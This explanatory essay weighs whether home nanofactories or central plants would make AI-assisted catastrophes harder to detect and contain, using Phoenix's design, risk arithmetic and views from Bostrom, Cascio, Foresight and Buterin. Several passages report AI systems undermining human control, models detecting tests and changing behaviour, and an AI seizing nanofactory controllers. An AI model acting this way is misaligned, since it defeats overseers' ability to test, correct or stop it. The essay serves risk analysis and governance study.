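# Home nanofactories and AI-enabled catastrophe: would dispersed production be harder or easier to detect and contain?

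## What a home nanofactory would be, and what detecting and containing a catastrophe involves

No nanofactory exists. It is a proposed machine, perhaps the size of an oven, that would turn simple chemicals into finished goods, with almost every atom in the place a design file specifies. It could also make the parts of another nanofactory. If such machines became cheap, people might own them the way they now own printers, and production would move from factories into private homes. Alternatively, the technology might stay in a few large plants that ship goods to customers. It isn't obvious which arrangement would make a catastrophe easier to notice and stop. AI complicates the comparison because people could use it to design weapons for a nanofactory to build, and an AI system might itself come to operate nanofactories for goals that nobody gave it.

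A home nanofactory would use atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects by guiding molecules to chosen positions under computer control. The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, and older texts call it molecular manufacturing. It has little in common with most present-day nanotechnology, which covers almost any work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation by a grant-making organisation, found little consensus on whether the process is feasible.

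Laboratories still work with a few atoms at a time. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can act on single atoms, to place two-carbon fragments at chosen sites on a silicon surface and build carbon chains step by step. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, cover both adding and removing atoms. The 4 kg block of diamond that a tabletop nanofactory would supposedly make in an afternoon contains about 2 × 10²⁶ atoms. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) treats joining atomically precise parts into ever larger ones as a future step that will require solving problems of power, control and assembly rate. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically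 Precise Manufacturing*, also describe scaling up as a huge barrier, since every step from micro to macro adds points at which the process can fail.

### From feedstock to finished product

A nanofactory would take in chemicals, called feedstock, as its raw material. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler has in mind small molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.

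In a nanofactory, tiny mechanical devices would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a growing part and make it bond only there. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a flask and react wherever they happen to collide in the right way. The ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins in living cells, is a partial precedent for a nanofactory. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, an essay for readers in the effective altruism movement, takes the ribosome as proof that nanoscale machines can do atomically precise assembly. It also acknowledges that nature has no comparable example of the stiff, fast machinery, working in a vacuum, that a nanofactory would need.

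A single device of this kind would be too slow to make anything large enough to pick up. Chris Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculated that at a million atoms per second it would need more than a billion years to build one gram. A nanofactory would therefore run enormous numbers of these devices, which Phoenix calls fabricators, in parallel, with each making one small block. Larger machinery would join the blocks through convergent assembly, in which eight cubes form one cube twice as wide, eight of those form the next size up, and so on until the product is complete.

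In Phoenix's version, the starting block is a cube 200 nanometres across. If solid, it holds about 1.4 billion atoms, and it has room for a simple computer processor. Nineteen rounds of joining, each doubling the width, produce a cube about 10.5 cm across (200 nm × 2¹⁹) that contains 8¹⁹, or about 1.44 × 10¹⁷, of the original blocks. Only making the first blocks involves chemistry. After that, machinery pushes the blocks together so that ridges on their faces interlock, and moving them through all nineteen stages takes a few seconds. A product therefore takes roughly as long to make as one fabricator takes to make one block. Products can also unfold after they leave the machine, so they may end up larger than the nanofactory.

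### Phoenix's design

Phoenix's paper remains the most detailed published design. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace its layout to earlier schemes by Drexler and by Merkle himself, and Treder, in *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, presented it to the public as a study for a "personal-size nanofactory". (Treder was promoting the work of his own organisation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix directed research.)

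The machine measures about 94 by 92 by 41 cm without its outer panels, slightly more than the volume of a washing machine. Its solid structure weighs 9.4 kg, of which about 7 kg is fabricators and computers. The cooling channels take up about 230 litres, so if the coolant is roughly as dense as water, a machine in operation would weigh well over 200 kg, too much for one person to carry.

Phoenix's design makes up to 4 kg of product in each production cycle, which lasts about three hours. That time is based on Merkle's estimate that a fabricator of his own design would place a billion atoms in 28 hours. The signalling method limited the speed of Merkle's fabricator, but Phoenix's design does not use it, and Merkle thought the mechanism itself could run ten times faster. At that speed, placing a billion atoms would take a little under three hours, and a solid block of 1.4 billion would take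 about four. Merkle also suggested a much higher speed that would cut the cycle to fifteen minutes, but Phoenix suspected this was too aggressive.

A nanofactory's replication time is the time it needs to build a copy of itself. At 4 kg per cycle, building a 9.4 kg machine takes between two and three cycles. Phoenix adds another cycle to replace blocks that background radiation spoils during construction, for a total of three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours. (The overview near the start of the same paper gives "as little as fifteen hours", which does not quite agree.) In the 2015 conversation, Drexler gave a far shorter estimate of about 1,000 seconds to make the parts for another metre-scale nanofactory, given enough energy and cooling.

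Phoenix warns that any numerical results "must be viewed with suspicion", and describes the three-hour cycle as "plausible, though not defensible". More fundamentally, the design assumes a working fabricator that can build parts as complex as itself from dissolved chemicals, and nobody has one. The numbers are best read as a worked example of what a home machine might be like if such a fabricator existed. Some of them could be badly wrong without changing the picture much. The essay on nanotechnology strategy sets a threshold for machines that would have large consequences: they must produce their own weight in goods within three days, at $1,000 per kilogram or less. Phoenix's machine would produce its own dry weight in about seven hours, so even if it were ten times slower, it would still be close to the threshold for speed. He thought it suitable for home use if it ran more slowly to limit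 heat, which implies that a household machine would take longer than three hours per cycle.

A nanofactory that can copy itself is closer to a machine tool that can make machine tools than to "grey goo", the tiny free-living replicators that would consume the natural world. It stays in one place and does nothing without power, feedstock and instructions. Drexler argues that factory-style machinery has nothing to do with grey goo, and that dangerous products would have to be made on purpose. Open Philanthropy was concerned that somebody could produce new weapons quickly, cheaply and at scale from an extremely small manufacturing base.

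### Where the machines stand, and who decides what they build

A home nanofactory is a nanofactory in a private household that makes goods on demand. A central plant is one of a small number of large production sites that make goods and ship them to users. Where a nanofactory is located does not determine who decides what it builds, though discussions of home nanofactories often assume that owners control the machines in their houses and that machines in large plants are responsibly supervised. Either location could have a locked nanofactory, which can make only approved designs, or an unlocked one, which makes any design it receives, including more unlocked nanofactories.

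| | Locked | Unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Private home** | A household machine that makes clothes, tools and electronics from an approved catalogue, and cannot make another nanofactory | Phoenix's tabletop machine on open sale, which its owner could use to make a second one for a neighbour |
| **Central plant** | A plant whose machines can make only approved medical devices, whoever happens to run it | A plant that builds whatever its operator orders, weapons and nanofactories included |

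Several authors have recommended or predicted alternatives to the unlocked home machine. Drexler recommended "restricted" nanofactories that can make only a narrow range of products, which their makers might carefully widen over time. The paper *limited expensive nanofactories*, on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, predicts on economic grounds that billion-dollar industrial plants will be able to build nanofactories long before tabletop machines can. It also predicts that tabletop machines will be as common as laser printers and will make almost anything except programmable equipment of their own kind. That world would fill two cells of the table, with partly locked machines in homes and unlocked ones in the plants that supply them. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, doubted that existing manufacturers would pay to develop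 a product so damaging to their business and then allow its unrestricted sale and use.

Home machines might make a catastrophe harder to stop because they were in homes or because they were unlocked, and the two causes would call for different remedies. Devices that people can already buy give some evidence about which cause would matter. A personal fabricator is any general-purpose making machine an individual can own. The category includes the hypothetical home nanofactory, 3D printers, and benchtop DNA synthesizers, which make strands of DNA to order.

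### Misuse, loss of control and what AI adds

AI could be involved in a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI and fabricators. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that pursues goals its operators did not intend and that they cannot stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes much the same distinction, grouping biological and chemical weapons with cyberattacks under malicious use and placing loss of control among malfunctions.

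Definitions of loss of control vary in breadth. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's wording, which covers only cases where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which an AI system actively undermines it. Active undermining matters most here because it involves an adversary. Misuse can also lead to loss of control. For example, somebody might deliberately release a highly autonomous system and then find that nobody can regain control of it.

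AI mainly gives people who mean harm design skill they lack. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which warned that AI systems are getting better at tasks such as pathogen design and so lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. Applying this to nanofactories is partly guesswork. In its favour, Phoenix estimates that a nanofactory product could contain over a billion times as many parts as conventional machinery of the same volume. He adds that anything simple enough for an unaided person to understand would be almost entirely empty space or inert mass. How much of the machine's potential anyone could use would then depend on good design software. Drexler, however, thinks that designing with hard materials is simple and that fabrication is the difficult part. If he is right, AI would matter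 less once the machines existed, because a moderately skilled person could design products without it.

An AI system could also operate the nanofactory. Phoenix's design fully automates fabrication, assembly and error recovery, so an AI system with access to the controls would need people for little more than supplying power and feedstock and carrying the products away. It is not settled how likely such a system is to act against the people who run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports evidence that current systems use their limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios.

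### The stages of a catastrophe

Detection means learning of dangerous production or use early enough to act. Containment means limiting the spread and damage after it has begun. Both involve different work in practice depending on how far events have gone. A catastrophe involving nanofactories would pass through roughly six stages: intent, design, acquisition of a machine and materials, production, use, and spread.

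At the stage of intent, a person or group decides to do harm, or an AI system comes to pursue a harmful end. Police and intelligence services detect human intent through informants, intercepted messages and careless talk, and AI companies may see it in their customers' requests. An AI system may have no human conspirators who could inform on it, so detection depends on testing the system and monitoring its behaviour. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press notice for the International AI Safety Report, describes a known weakness of testing, which is that some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. There is nothing to contain yet, so the options are to arrest the plotters, or to restrict the model or switch it off. The location of the nanofactories makes almost no difference at this stage.

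The project next needs a design file that a nanofactory can execute. Detection at this stage means noticing a suspicious request to a design tool or the transfer of a file that authorities already know is dangerous. A design tool can stop the project by refusing the request, but a file already in circulation is very hard to recall. Phoenix estimates that the file for an entire nanofactory would be around 100 gigabytes, with 10 gigabytes as an optimistic figure and a terabyte as the worst case. Any of these would fit on a consumer hard drive.

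Arms control has traditionally relied in large part on watching chokepoints at the stage when an attacker acquires a machine and materials. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control, so watching or blocking it affects everyone downstream. Detection might mean spotting an odd order, a theft or an unregistered machine. If production is confined to central plants, an attacker has to get into a plant, corrupt someone who works there or get a harmful order past its checks. An attacker with a home machine may have owned it for years, leaving only the feedstock or an attempt to defeat the lock to detect. An attacker also need not acquire a complete nanofactory. Phoenix calculates that a single microscopic fabricator could grow into a full-sized machine in about 40 days, if every intermediate design worked the first time.

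Containment in the strict sense begins at production. Detecting production means learning that a particular machine is making a particular dangerous thing, whether from the machine's records, an inspection or physical traces such as power use. Containing it means stopping the run and seizing the machine and whatever it has made. On Phoenix's figures, the first 4 kg would be ready in an afternoon, so monthly inspections would rarely detect production in time, but an automatic alarm might.

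Once somebody uses the product, detection means recognising the attack and tracing it to its source. This is easy with an explosion but slow with a pathogen, where the first sign may be a cluster of sick patients whose doctors have no reason to suspect an attack. Containment at this stage relies on medicine, evacuation and physical defence, much of which does not depend on how or where the weapon was made, although the origin still matters if the attacker can make more.

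Containment depends on what is spreading. If the product spreads by itself, as a pathogen does, containment means quarantine and treatment. If unlocked machines spread by making others, authorities have to find and seize them faster than they multiply. A third possibility is a shared compromise, a single flaw or takeover that affects many machines at once because they share software or a controller. It could unlock a million home machines on the same day, or give one intruder control of a whole network of central plants. Containing it means isolating the machines from their controller and repairing them, which is much harder if an AI system holds the controller and resists. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its response framework on the difference between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. An AI system that could make its own replacement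 hardware, in places nobody had listed, would have a way to turn the first kind of case into the second.

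## The case that home production makes catastrophe harder to stop

Making weapons in quantity today requires a workshop or factory, suppliers and usually staff, all of which the authorities can notice. An unlocked nanofactory at home would replace most of these. The case against home production is that once enough people own such a machine, somebody will use it for mass harm, and nobody else will be able to detect it in advance.

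In April 2000, before Phoenix's design, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", words that open the Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Phoenix and Treder's organisation, later applied the same worry to nanofactories. Its *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* describes "unrestricted availability" of the technology as a grave risk, because "angry individuals" as well as hostile governments could wreak havoc with its products, especially surveillance networks, aerospace weapons and microscopic devices for attacking people. In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, Phoenix and Treder (2008) wrote that most nanoscale technologies pose no significant risk of global catastrophe, but that molecular manufacturing may pose several risks "of global scope and high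 probability".

Open Philanthropy expected weapons to become easier to make, partly because nanofactories could produce everything modern industry makes, and more. It guessed that new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the most worrying products. It also said an individual or small group might be able to mass-produce weapons cheaply, but based this on unpublished conversations. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours goes further, suggesting that widespread access could let people "unilaterally produce things as destructive as nuclear weapons".

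Much of this literature is about governments. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, for example, warns of countries stockpiling huge numbers of cheap weapons. But a government that wanted such weapons could build them in its own plant, whether or not households had nanofactories. The case against home production therefore has to rest on what individuals and small groups would do.

### What a home machine lets an attacker skip

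Suppose somebody wants several hundred armed drones, and only central plants can make them. Even if the order gets past the plant's checks, employees may report it. The drones then have to travel to the buyer, and an inspector could open the shipment.

An attacker with an unlocked home machine places no order and has no co-workers, and there is no shipment to inspect before the attack. The only regular purchase is feedstock, which every other owner buys too. Open Philanthropy also expected on-site production to speed up designing, building and testing prototypes. This would help any inventor, but it would also let an attacker fail many times in private.

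The remaining obstacle is expertise. A person who can't design a weapon has to recruit somebody who can, and every recruit is a possible informant. If an AI system supplied the design, the attacker could work alone. This step is less certain than the others because it depends on whether AI systems would help with such a request and on how much skill nanofactory design takes. Phoenix and Drexler disagree about how much skill is needed.

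Computer viruses offer a small precedent. Freitas and Merkle reproduce a passage in which the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, citing the large number of existing viruses and worms, warns about "irresponsible hobbyists" who might release self-replicating machines for the challenge of it. The Center thought society probably could not tolerate a community of "script kiddies", meaning aspiring hackers who release malicious programs they lack the skill to write. Freitas and Merkle add a journalist's account of an Austrian programmer whose website offered a virus generator. The journalist named a virus, ticked a few options for the damage it should do, and received a working 3-kilobyte file, because the programmer had already supplied all the skill needed. The only safeguard was a notice that spreading the virus would be illegal.

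The comparison shows how easily skill can spread from a few experts to many other people, but it is weaker evidence of how many people would attempt mass murder. Someone who releases a computer virus for fun may have no wish to kill, and today's cyberattacks are far less destructive than the weapons at issue here. But a hobbyist who underestimates what a replicator will do could cause a catastrophe by accident, so counting only people who intend to kill would understate the danger.

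### Why a few dangerous owners would be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Civilisation would be in danger even though one person would struggle to bomb hundreds of cities without getting caught. In a large population, hundreds of people might each destroy one city without coordinating or even knowing of one another.

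Bostrom calls the people who would act in this way the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives could include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or a wish to see what would happen, and punishment would not deter all of them. He defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, with today's limited policing and global governance, these people would be extremely likely to devastate civilisation. He leaves open whether any such technology can be discovered, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none can.

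Bostrom also suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers should sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that people would not own the machines themselves. Choosing central plants over home nanofactories would follow the same approach. But he mentions atomically precise manufacturing only as a possible source of conflict between states, so applying the Type-1 argument to household machines extends it beyond his examples.

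### Working through the numbers

If 100 million households owned unlocked nanofactories, and each owner had a 1 in 100 million chance per year of attempting mass harm, there would be an average of one attempt a year. If owners acted independently, about 63% of years would have at least one attempt, and some would have several.

Let *N* be the number of machines, *p* the yearly chance that an owner makes an attempt, and *s* the share of attempts that the authorities stop. The chance of at least one unstopped attempt in a year is 1 − e^(−*Np*(1−*s*)). When that chance is small, it is close to *Np*(1−*s*), the average number of attempts that get through each year. If owners make an average of one attempt a year, keeping the chance near 1% means stopping about 99% of attempts.

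These probabilities are illustrative. Nobody can measure how often people would misuse a machine that doesn't exist, and the answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Capable attempts per year | Share to stop |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 99% |
| 1 billion machines | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 million machines | 0.01 | Almost none |
| Yearly chance of 1 in 10 million per owner | 10 | 99.9% |
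| Yearly chance of 1 in 1 billion per owner | 0.1 | 90% |
| Half of those who try have the necessary skill | 0.5 | 98% |
| One in 100 of those who try has the necessary skill | 0.01 | Almost none |
| Society accepts a 10% yearly risk | 1 | 89% |
| Society accepts only a 0.1% yearly risk | 1 | 99.9% |

AI enters the calculation through the two rows on skill. If only one would-be attacker in 100 could design a working weapon, the yearly risk would stay near 1% even if the police stopped no one. If AI raised that proportion to one in two without making any owner more malicious, the authorities would have to stop 98% of capable attempts to keep the risk near 1%.

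Bostrom's own guess about motives is more pessimistic than the starting figure. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 100 dangerous people among 100 million owners. This is a share of people, not a yearly rate, so the number of attempts each year depends on when they act. If 100 people each made one attempt, spread evenly over 50 years, there would be two attempts a year, and the authorities would have to stop 99.5% of them to keep the risk of an unstopped attempt to 1% a year. If all 100 tried in the first year, the authorities would have to stop 99.99%. Even a steady risk of 1% a year adds up to about a 39% chance of at least one unstopped attempt in 50 years.

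Searching for one attacker among 100 million owners would also produce many false alarms. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 innocent owners each year, investigators would have to visit about 100,000 homes a year to look for an average of one attacker. Bostrom imagines that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require the system to wrongly flag no more than one owner in a million each year.

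Under central production, the same 100 million households would contain the same dangerous people, but they would be customers of a plant, which adds a series of checks. The individual checks need not be very good. Suppose screening of orders stops 80% of attempts, employees report 80% of those that remain, and inspection of shipments catches 75% of the rest. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1%, of attempts get through, which meets the 99% target. Without the inspections, the yearly chance of an unstopped attempt rises to about 4%. With only the order screening, it is about 18%, and with no checks it returns to 63%.

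I think this loss of checks matters more to the argument than the number of owners does.

A large population of owners is dangerous mainly because each could produce a weapon without involving anyone else. The example also favors central plants by assuming that honest people run them and that an attacker who fools the order desk is no more likely than anyone else to fool the inspectors. A home machine that builds only approved designs might restore some of the screening without a plant.

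### Whether one machine is enough

The calculation counts attempts, which would not necessarily be catastrophes. Bostrom sets his threshold for the devastation of civilisation at the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. If each successful attack killed a million people, it would take about 1,200 attacks to kill that many. At one attempt a year, that would be twelve centuries, even if nobody stopped any.

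A single machine could cause a catastrophe only if its product spread by itself or killed on an enormous scale in some other way. Bostrom draws the same distinction. He thinks the world might not quite be vulnerable, in his sense, if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb, but that it would be if the same team could make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release.

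It is far from clear that a home nanofactory could make anything of the second kind. A nanofactory rearranges atoms but cannot turn one element into another, so an owner who printed enrichment centrifuges would still need uranium to put in them. A free-living replicator would need much more than a nanofactory's fabricators, which do nothing once removed from the machine. According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, it would also have to move around, break down random chemicals into feedstock, and carry a protective shell and a complete set of blueprints with computers to read them. Fitting all of this into one tiny device would take substantial engineering. The products that could make one machine enough to cause a catastrophe are therefore among the hardest to design, so the argument depends heavily on how much AI can help design them.

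Supporters of the argument can reply that an unlocked machine can build more machines, so an attacker need not be limited to the output of one. They can also reply that nobody knows how destructive the worst product would be. Bostrom suggests that if a technology let an average person kill at least a million people, it might be roughly as likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Because of this uncertainty, he expects that halving the number of dangerous people would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Halving is a small change when the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere across several factors of ten.

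The first reply applies to unlocked machines anywhere, not just in homes. The second is a good reason for caution but gives no evidence that a nanofactory would belong at the destructive end of the range. A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. If an attack killed a million people every few years, that would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, even if civilisation survived.

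### Whether attempts are independent

Attacks may come in clusters. Bostrom expects one successful attack to draw attention to the idea and attract imitators. Suppose ten attempts arrive together once a decade instead of one each year. If each has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6% per cluster, or just under 1% a year, so clustering alone hardly changes the risk.

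If ten attackers used the same design file, and the authorities had no way to detect that particular weapon, all ten might succeed, even if the authorities had stopped 99% of earlier plots. The first attack could show the authorities what to look for and win public support for stricter controls, but they would have to act before the imitators did.

An attacker who needs accomplices is easier to stop because any of them might inform the police. Suppose an attack needs five people, and each of the leader's four accomplices has a 20% chance of informing. At least one would inform in about 59% of plots. A lone attacker with an AI system avoids that risk. The case against home production is therefore much weaker for weapons that still need a team, whether to design them, obtain a rare material or carry out the attack.

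### Whether defenders gain from the same machines

The simple calculation leaves out any benefit that nanofactories bring to defenders, probably wrongly. Medical improvements could make societies more resilient to pandemics, as 80,000 Hours points out, and Open Philanthropy asked whether some inherently defensive technology might neutralise the weapons. But defences would have to be very good to make policing much easier. If they prevented serious harm in half of the attacks that reached their targets, the authorities would need to stop 98% of attempts instead of 99%. If they prevented it in nine out of ten, stopping 90% would be enough.

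Freitas and Merkle take the danger seriously but reject a general ban. They expect a ban to fail and to slow responsible groups working on defences more than anyone else. They would prohibit only the most dangerous systems and regulate the rest according to risk. Because a small criminal minority would break the rules anyway, they also want better monitoring and defences in place beforehand. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, predicts that defences against dangerous mechanical replicators should be at least as effective as those used against harmful biological ones. This is limited reassurance, because existing defences against disease have not prevented pandemics.

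The other side's best reply is that defences may not be ready in time. Bostrom accepts that protective technology can end a vulnerability, but only if it is affordable and already deployed when somebody attacks. He warns that a dangerous discovery could be used within hours or days. Freitas and Merkle themselves expect countermeasures against replicators to take significant effort to develop and deploy. An attacker with a working design and a machine that matches Phoenix's figures could make the first 4 kg of weapons in an afternoon.

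Bostrom's more general remedy is surveillance close enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an attack. For home nanofactories, that would mean watching what people make in their own houses. Phoenix and Treder would have reason to hesitate over this remedy, because their *Small Machines, Big Choices* lists "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing, alongside a fast-moving arms race that could lead to global war.

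## The case that central production is the greater danger

The checks on a central plant are meant to stop customers from misusing it. They offer much less protection against the people who run the plant, who choose which orders to accept and what to show an inspector. If only a few plants have nanofactories, whoever controls them, whether a government, a company, an insider or an AI system, can make anything the technology allows, and nobody outside could make anything comparable in response.

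An outsider would also struggle to catch up. Phoenix allows 40 days for growing a first machine from a single fabricator. During that time, an operator who already had machines could double their number roughly twice a day until power, feedstock or cooling ran short.

The calculation that put the yearly chance of an unstopped attack near 1% under central production assumed that honest people ran the plants, which amounts to setting the chance that somebody captures them at zero. Nobody knows the real chance of capture, but if it were 1% a year, it would roughly double the total. The captor could also do far more harm than a customer who had slipped one order past the screening.

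### Why somebody might capture the plants

*Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's book on cooperation and technology, gives several reasons to expect danger from a central authority. The chapter also acknowledges the danger from individuals, and suggests that desktop nanofactories could make separating uranium isotopes as easy as 3D printing is today. But it argues that a central authority also consists of individuals, and gives any malicious ones among them greater reach. The more power a position carries, the harder people compete for it, and the less likely it is that all of them mean well. Honest leaders are vulnerable too, because others can threaten them or try to replace them.

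The chapter is about a world government, and a company that runs nanofactories would start with much narrower powers. The difference might not last, since the company could make weapons that no police force or army could match.

Automation removes another safeguard, which is that people sometimes refuse orders or question what a machine tells them, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. The Foresight Institute worries that robotic enforcement would lack this safeguard. The same worry applies to production, since a plant full of automated machines like Phoenix's would have few employees who could report a suspicious order, and perhaps nobody who could refuse one from those in charge.

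A government that depended on a plant for its own weapons would inspect it poorly. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, sees a wider failure of oversight. U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin Reveals How to Fight 'Soulless' Centralization* (2025) summarises an essay in which he argues that the old checks on powerful actors have broken down, partly because of automation and economies of scale. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* quotes his complaint that technology executives and the American government are merging when they should balance each other.

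### Cascio's two distributed worlds

The futurist Jamais Cascio wrote four scenarios for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They differ in whether rule-making is central or distributed, and in whether society takes a precautionary approach to the technology or a "proactionary" one, which means pressing ahead with its use. The Foresight Institute quotes his account of the two scenarios with distributed rule-making.

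Cascio calls the proactionary scenario "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse" because it could go either way. Wide access to molecular manufacturing might make the world safer by letting more people recognise and respond to accidents and threats. It might also let "super-empowered angry individuals" cause destruction without warning, from anywhere. In the precautionary scenario, people use the same wide access to reduce poverty, hunger and global warming, which gives them time to decide what future they want. Anyone who tries to seize power there, including a state, faces a knowledgeable population with its own tools.

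Cascio leans towards the "Heaven" version but has doubts about both worlds. He thinks humanity would not last long if many people knew how to build a device that could blow up the planet. He acknowledges that some arguments about advanced molecular manufacturing come close to describing such a threat. He considers the precautionary distributed world the least likely of the four.

Cascio's best argument is that when a closed project leaks, committed criminals are more likely to obtain the technology than the people who might defend against them, so society takes on the risks of openness without the benefits. A nanofactory's design file would fit on a consumer hard drive, so a leak from a central plant is easy to imagine. But a leak might arm a few hundred people, while open sale would arm 100 million households. His argument therefore favours open sale only if ordinary owners could do a great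 deal to protect themselves with their machines.

His scenarios also change two things at once. In both distributed worlds, rule-making and access to the machines are both dispersed, but a government could allow nanofactories in every home and still decide centrally what they may build. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows*, a separate set of scenarios on which Cascio also worked, warns that a response that looks robust in one scenario may be dangerous in another.

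### What else could be distributed

The Foresight Institute took up Cascio's distributed worlds in its Decentralized Physical Security project, which examines whether open approaches can provide both privacy and security. Foresight co-founder Christine Peterson also promoted Open Source Sensing, which CIOL, a technology news site, describes as a bottom-up approach to sensors for security and environmental monitoring. According to destinyland's *Sensing Technology As Open Source's New Frontier*, Peterson expected that only open-source defences would be able to keep up with new weapons.

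The institute's most developed proposal is a "multipolar active shield", a network of sensors and defensive machines that many parties run while watching one another. The sensors would encrypt their recordings and release only those that met criteria the parties had agreed on in advance, much as a bomb-sniffing dog reacts to explosives and ignores everything else in a bag. If one party misused its part of the shield, the others would act together to shut that part down.

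The Foresight Institute fears that an active shield could amount to a permanent military takeover, and it admits it has no simple answer to the danger that one country will deploy its shield before others are ready. It also expects that people will be able to make substantial weapons in a small building, so they might have to give up some privacy at home. This would be close to the household surveillance that made Bostrom's remedy so unattractive, except that no single authority would run it.

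Buterin's philosophy, d/acc, combines decentralisation with "defensive acceleration". It aims to develop technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving central authorities more power (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). He warns that central authorities are often themselves the source of risk, and gives two examples from Covid. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, though the second claim remains disputed. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his earlier objection to "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" to save the world.

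Buterin also criticises people who want to distribute powerful technology without caring whether it favours defence, so his argument doesn't endorse unlocked home nanofactories. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects a constant risk of catastrophe, or a self-appointed protector who takes permanent control. His argument clearly supports distributing air filters and sensors, but it supports distributing a machine that makes both filters and weapons only if the filters would be more effective than the weapons. His most recent restatement, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), doesn't settle this. It discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

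The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a related argument about AI in his July 2026 essay *All Watched Over*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He thinks nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even an AI system that shares human values. Because more computing power makes AI systems more capable, he worries that a few organisations with enormous data centres, or the AI itself, could end up with most of the power by default. He wants checks and balances built into the technology from the start, and doubts that a centralised route would lead to a decentralised future. The same doubt applies to Drexler's suggestion that makers of restricted nanofactories might gradually loosen the restrictions, since a company that profits from them may never do so.

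Of these writers, only Cascio and the Foresight Institute discuss nanofactories at any length. Buterin writes mainly about AI and pandemics, though he mentions local manufacturing. Barak writes only about AI, and his reason for expecting concentration, that bigger data centres make better AI, may not apply to fabrication. Phoenix's nanofactory is small enough for a house and can copy itself, so nanofactories might spread out on their own if left to the market.

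### Whether more people would recognise a threat

Owning a nanofactory would not by itself teach anyone to recognise a weapon. Most people would download a design and press a button, and if Phoenix is right about how many parts the products would contain, few people could understand a product without software. They also could not see what a neighbour was making.

Household sensors are more promising. If 100 million homes had air sensors that could detect an unfamiliar pathogen, and each sensor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any day, there would be about 100,000 false alarms a day, far too many to investigate. But if investigators responded only when at least three sensors in a neighbourhood of 100 homes went off on the same day, they would have about 150 false alarms a day nationwide. A pathogen that spread through the neighbourhood would set off several sensors, so investigators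 would still find it.

Having many observers helps detect attacks that spread, once somebody has released the weapon, but does almost nothing to reveal a weapon being built in one house. The calculation also assumes that sensors fail independently, but a faulty software update could set off or silence all of them. Central plants could make the sensors just as well, so the benefit comes from having sensors in homes, whoever made them.

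### Whether homes could make their own defences

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) treats local production as one part of a larger defence against engineered pandemics. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, an AI system called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 with a dozen biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the AI enormous new powers but leaves everybody else's defences roughly where they are. He expects new manufacturing techniques to let people make filters, sensors and medical devices locally, without global supply chains.

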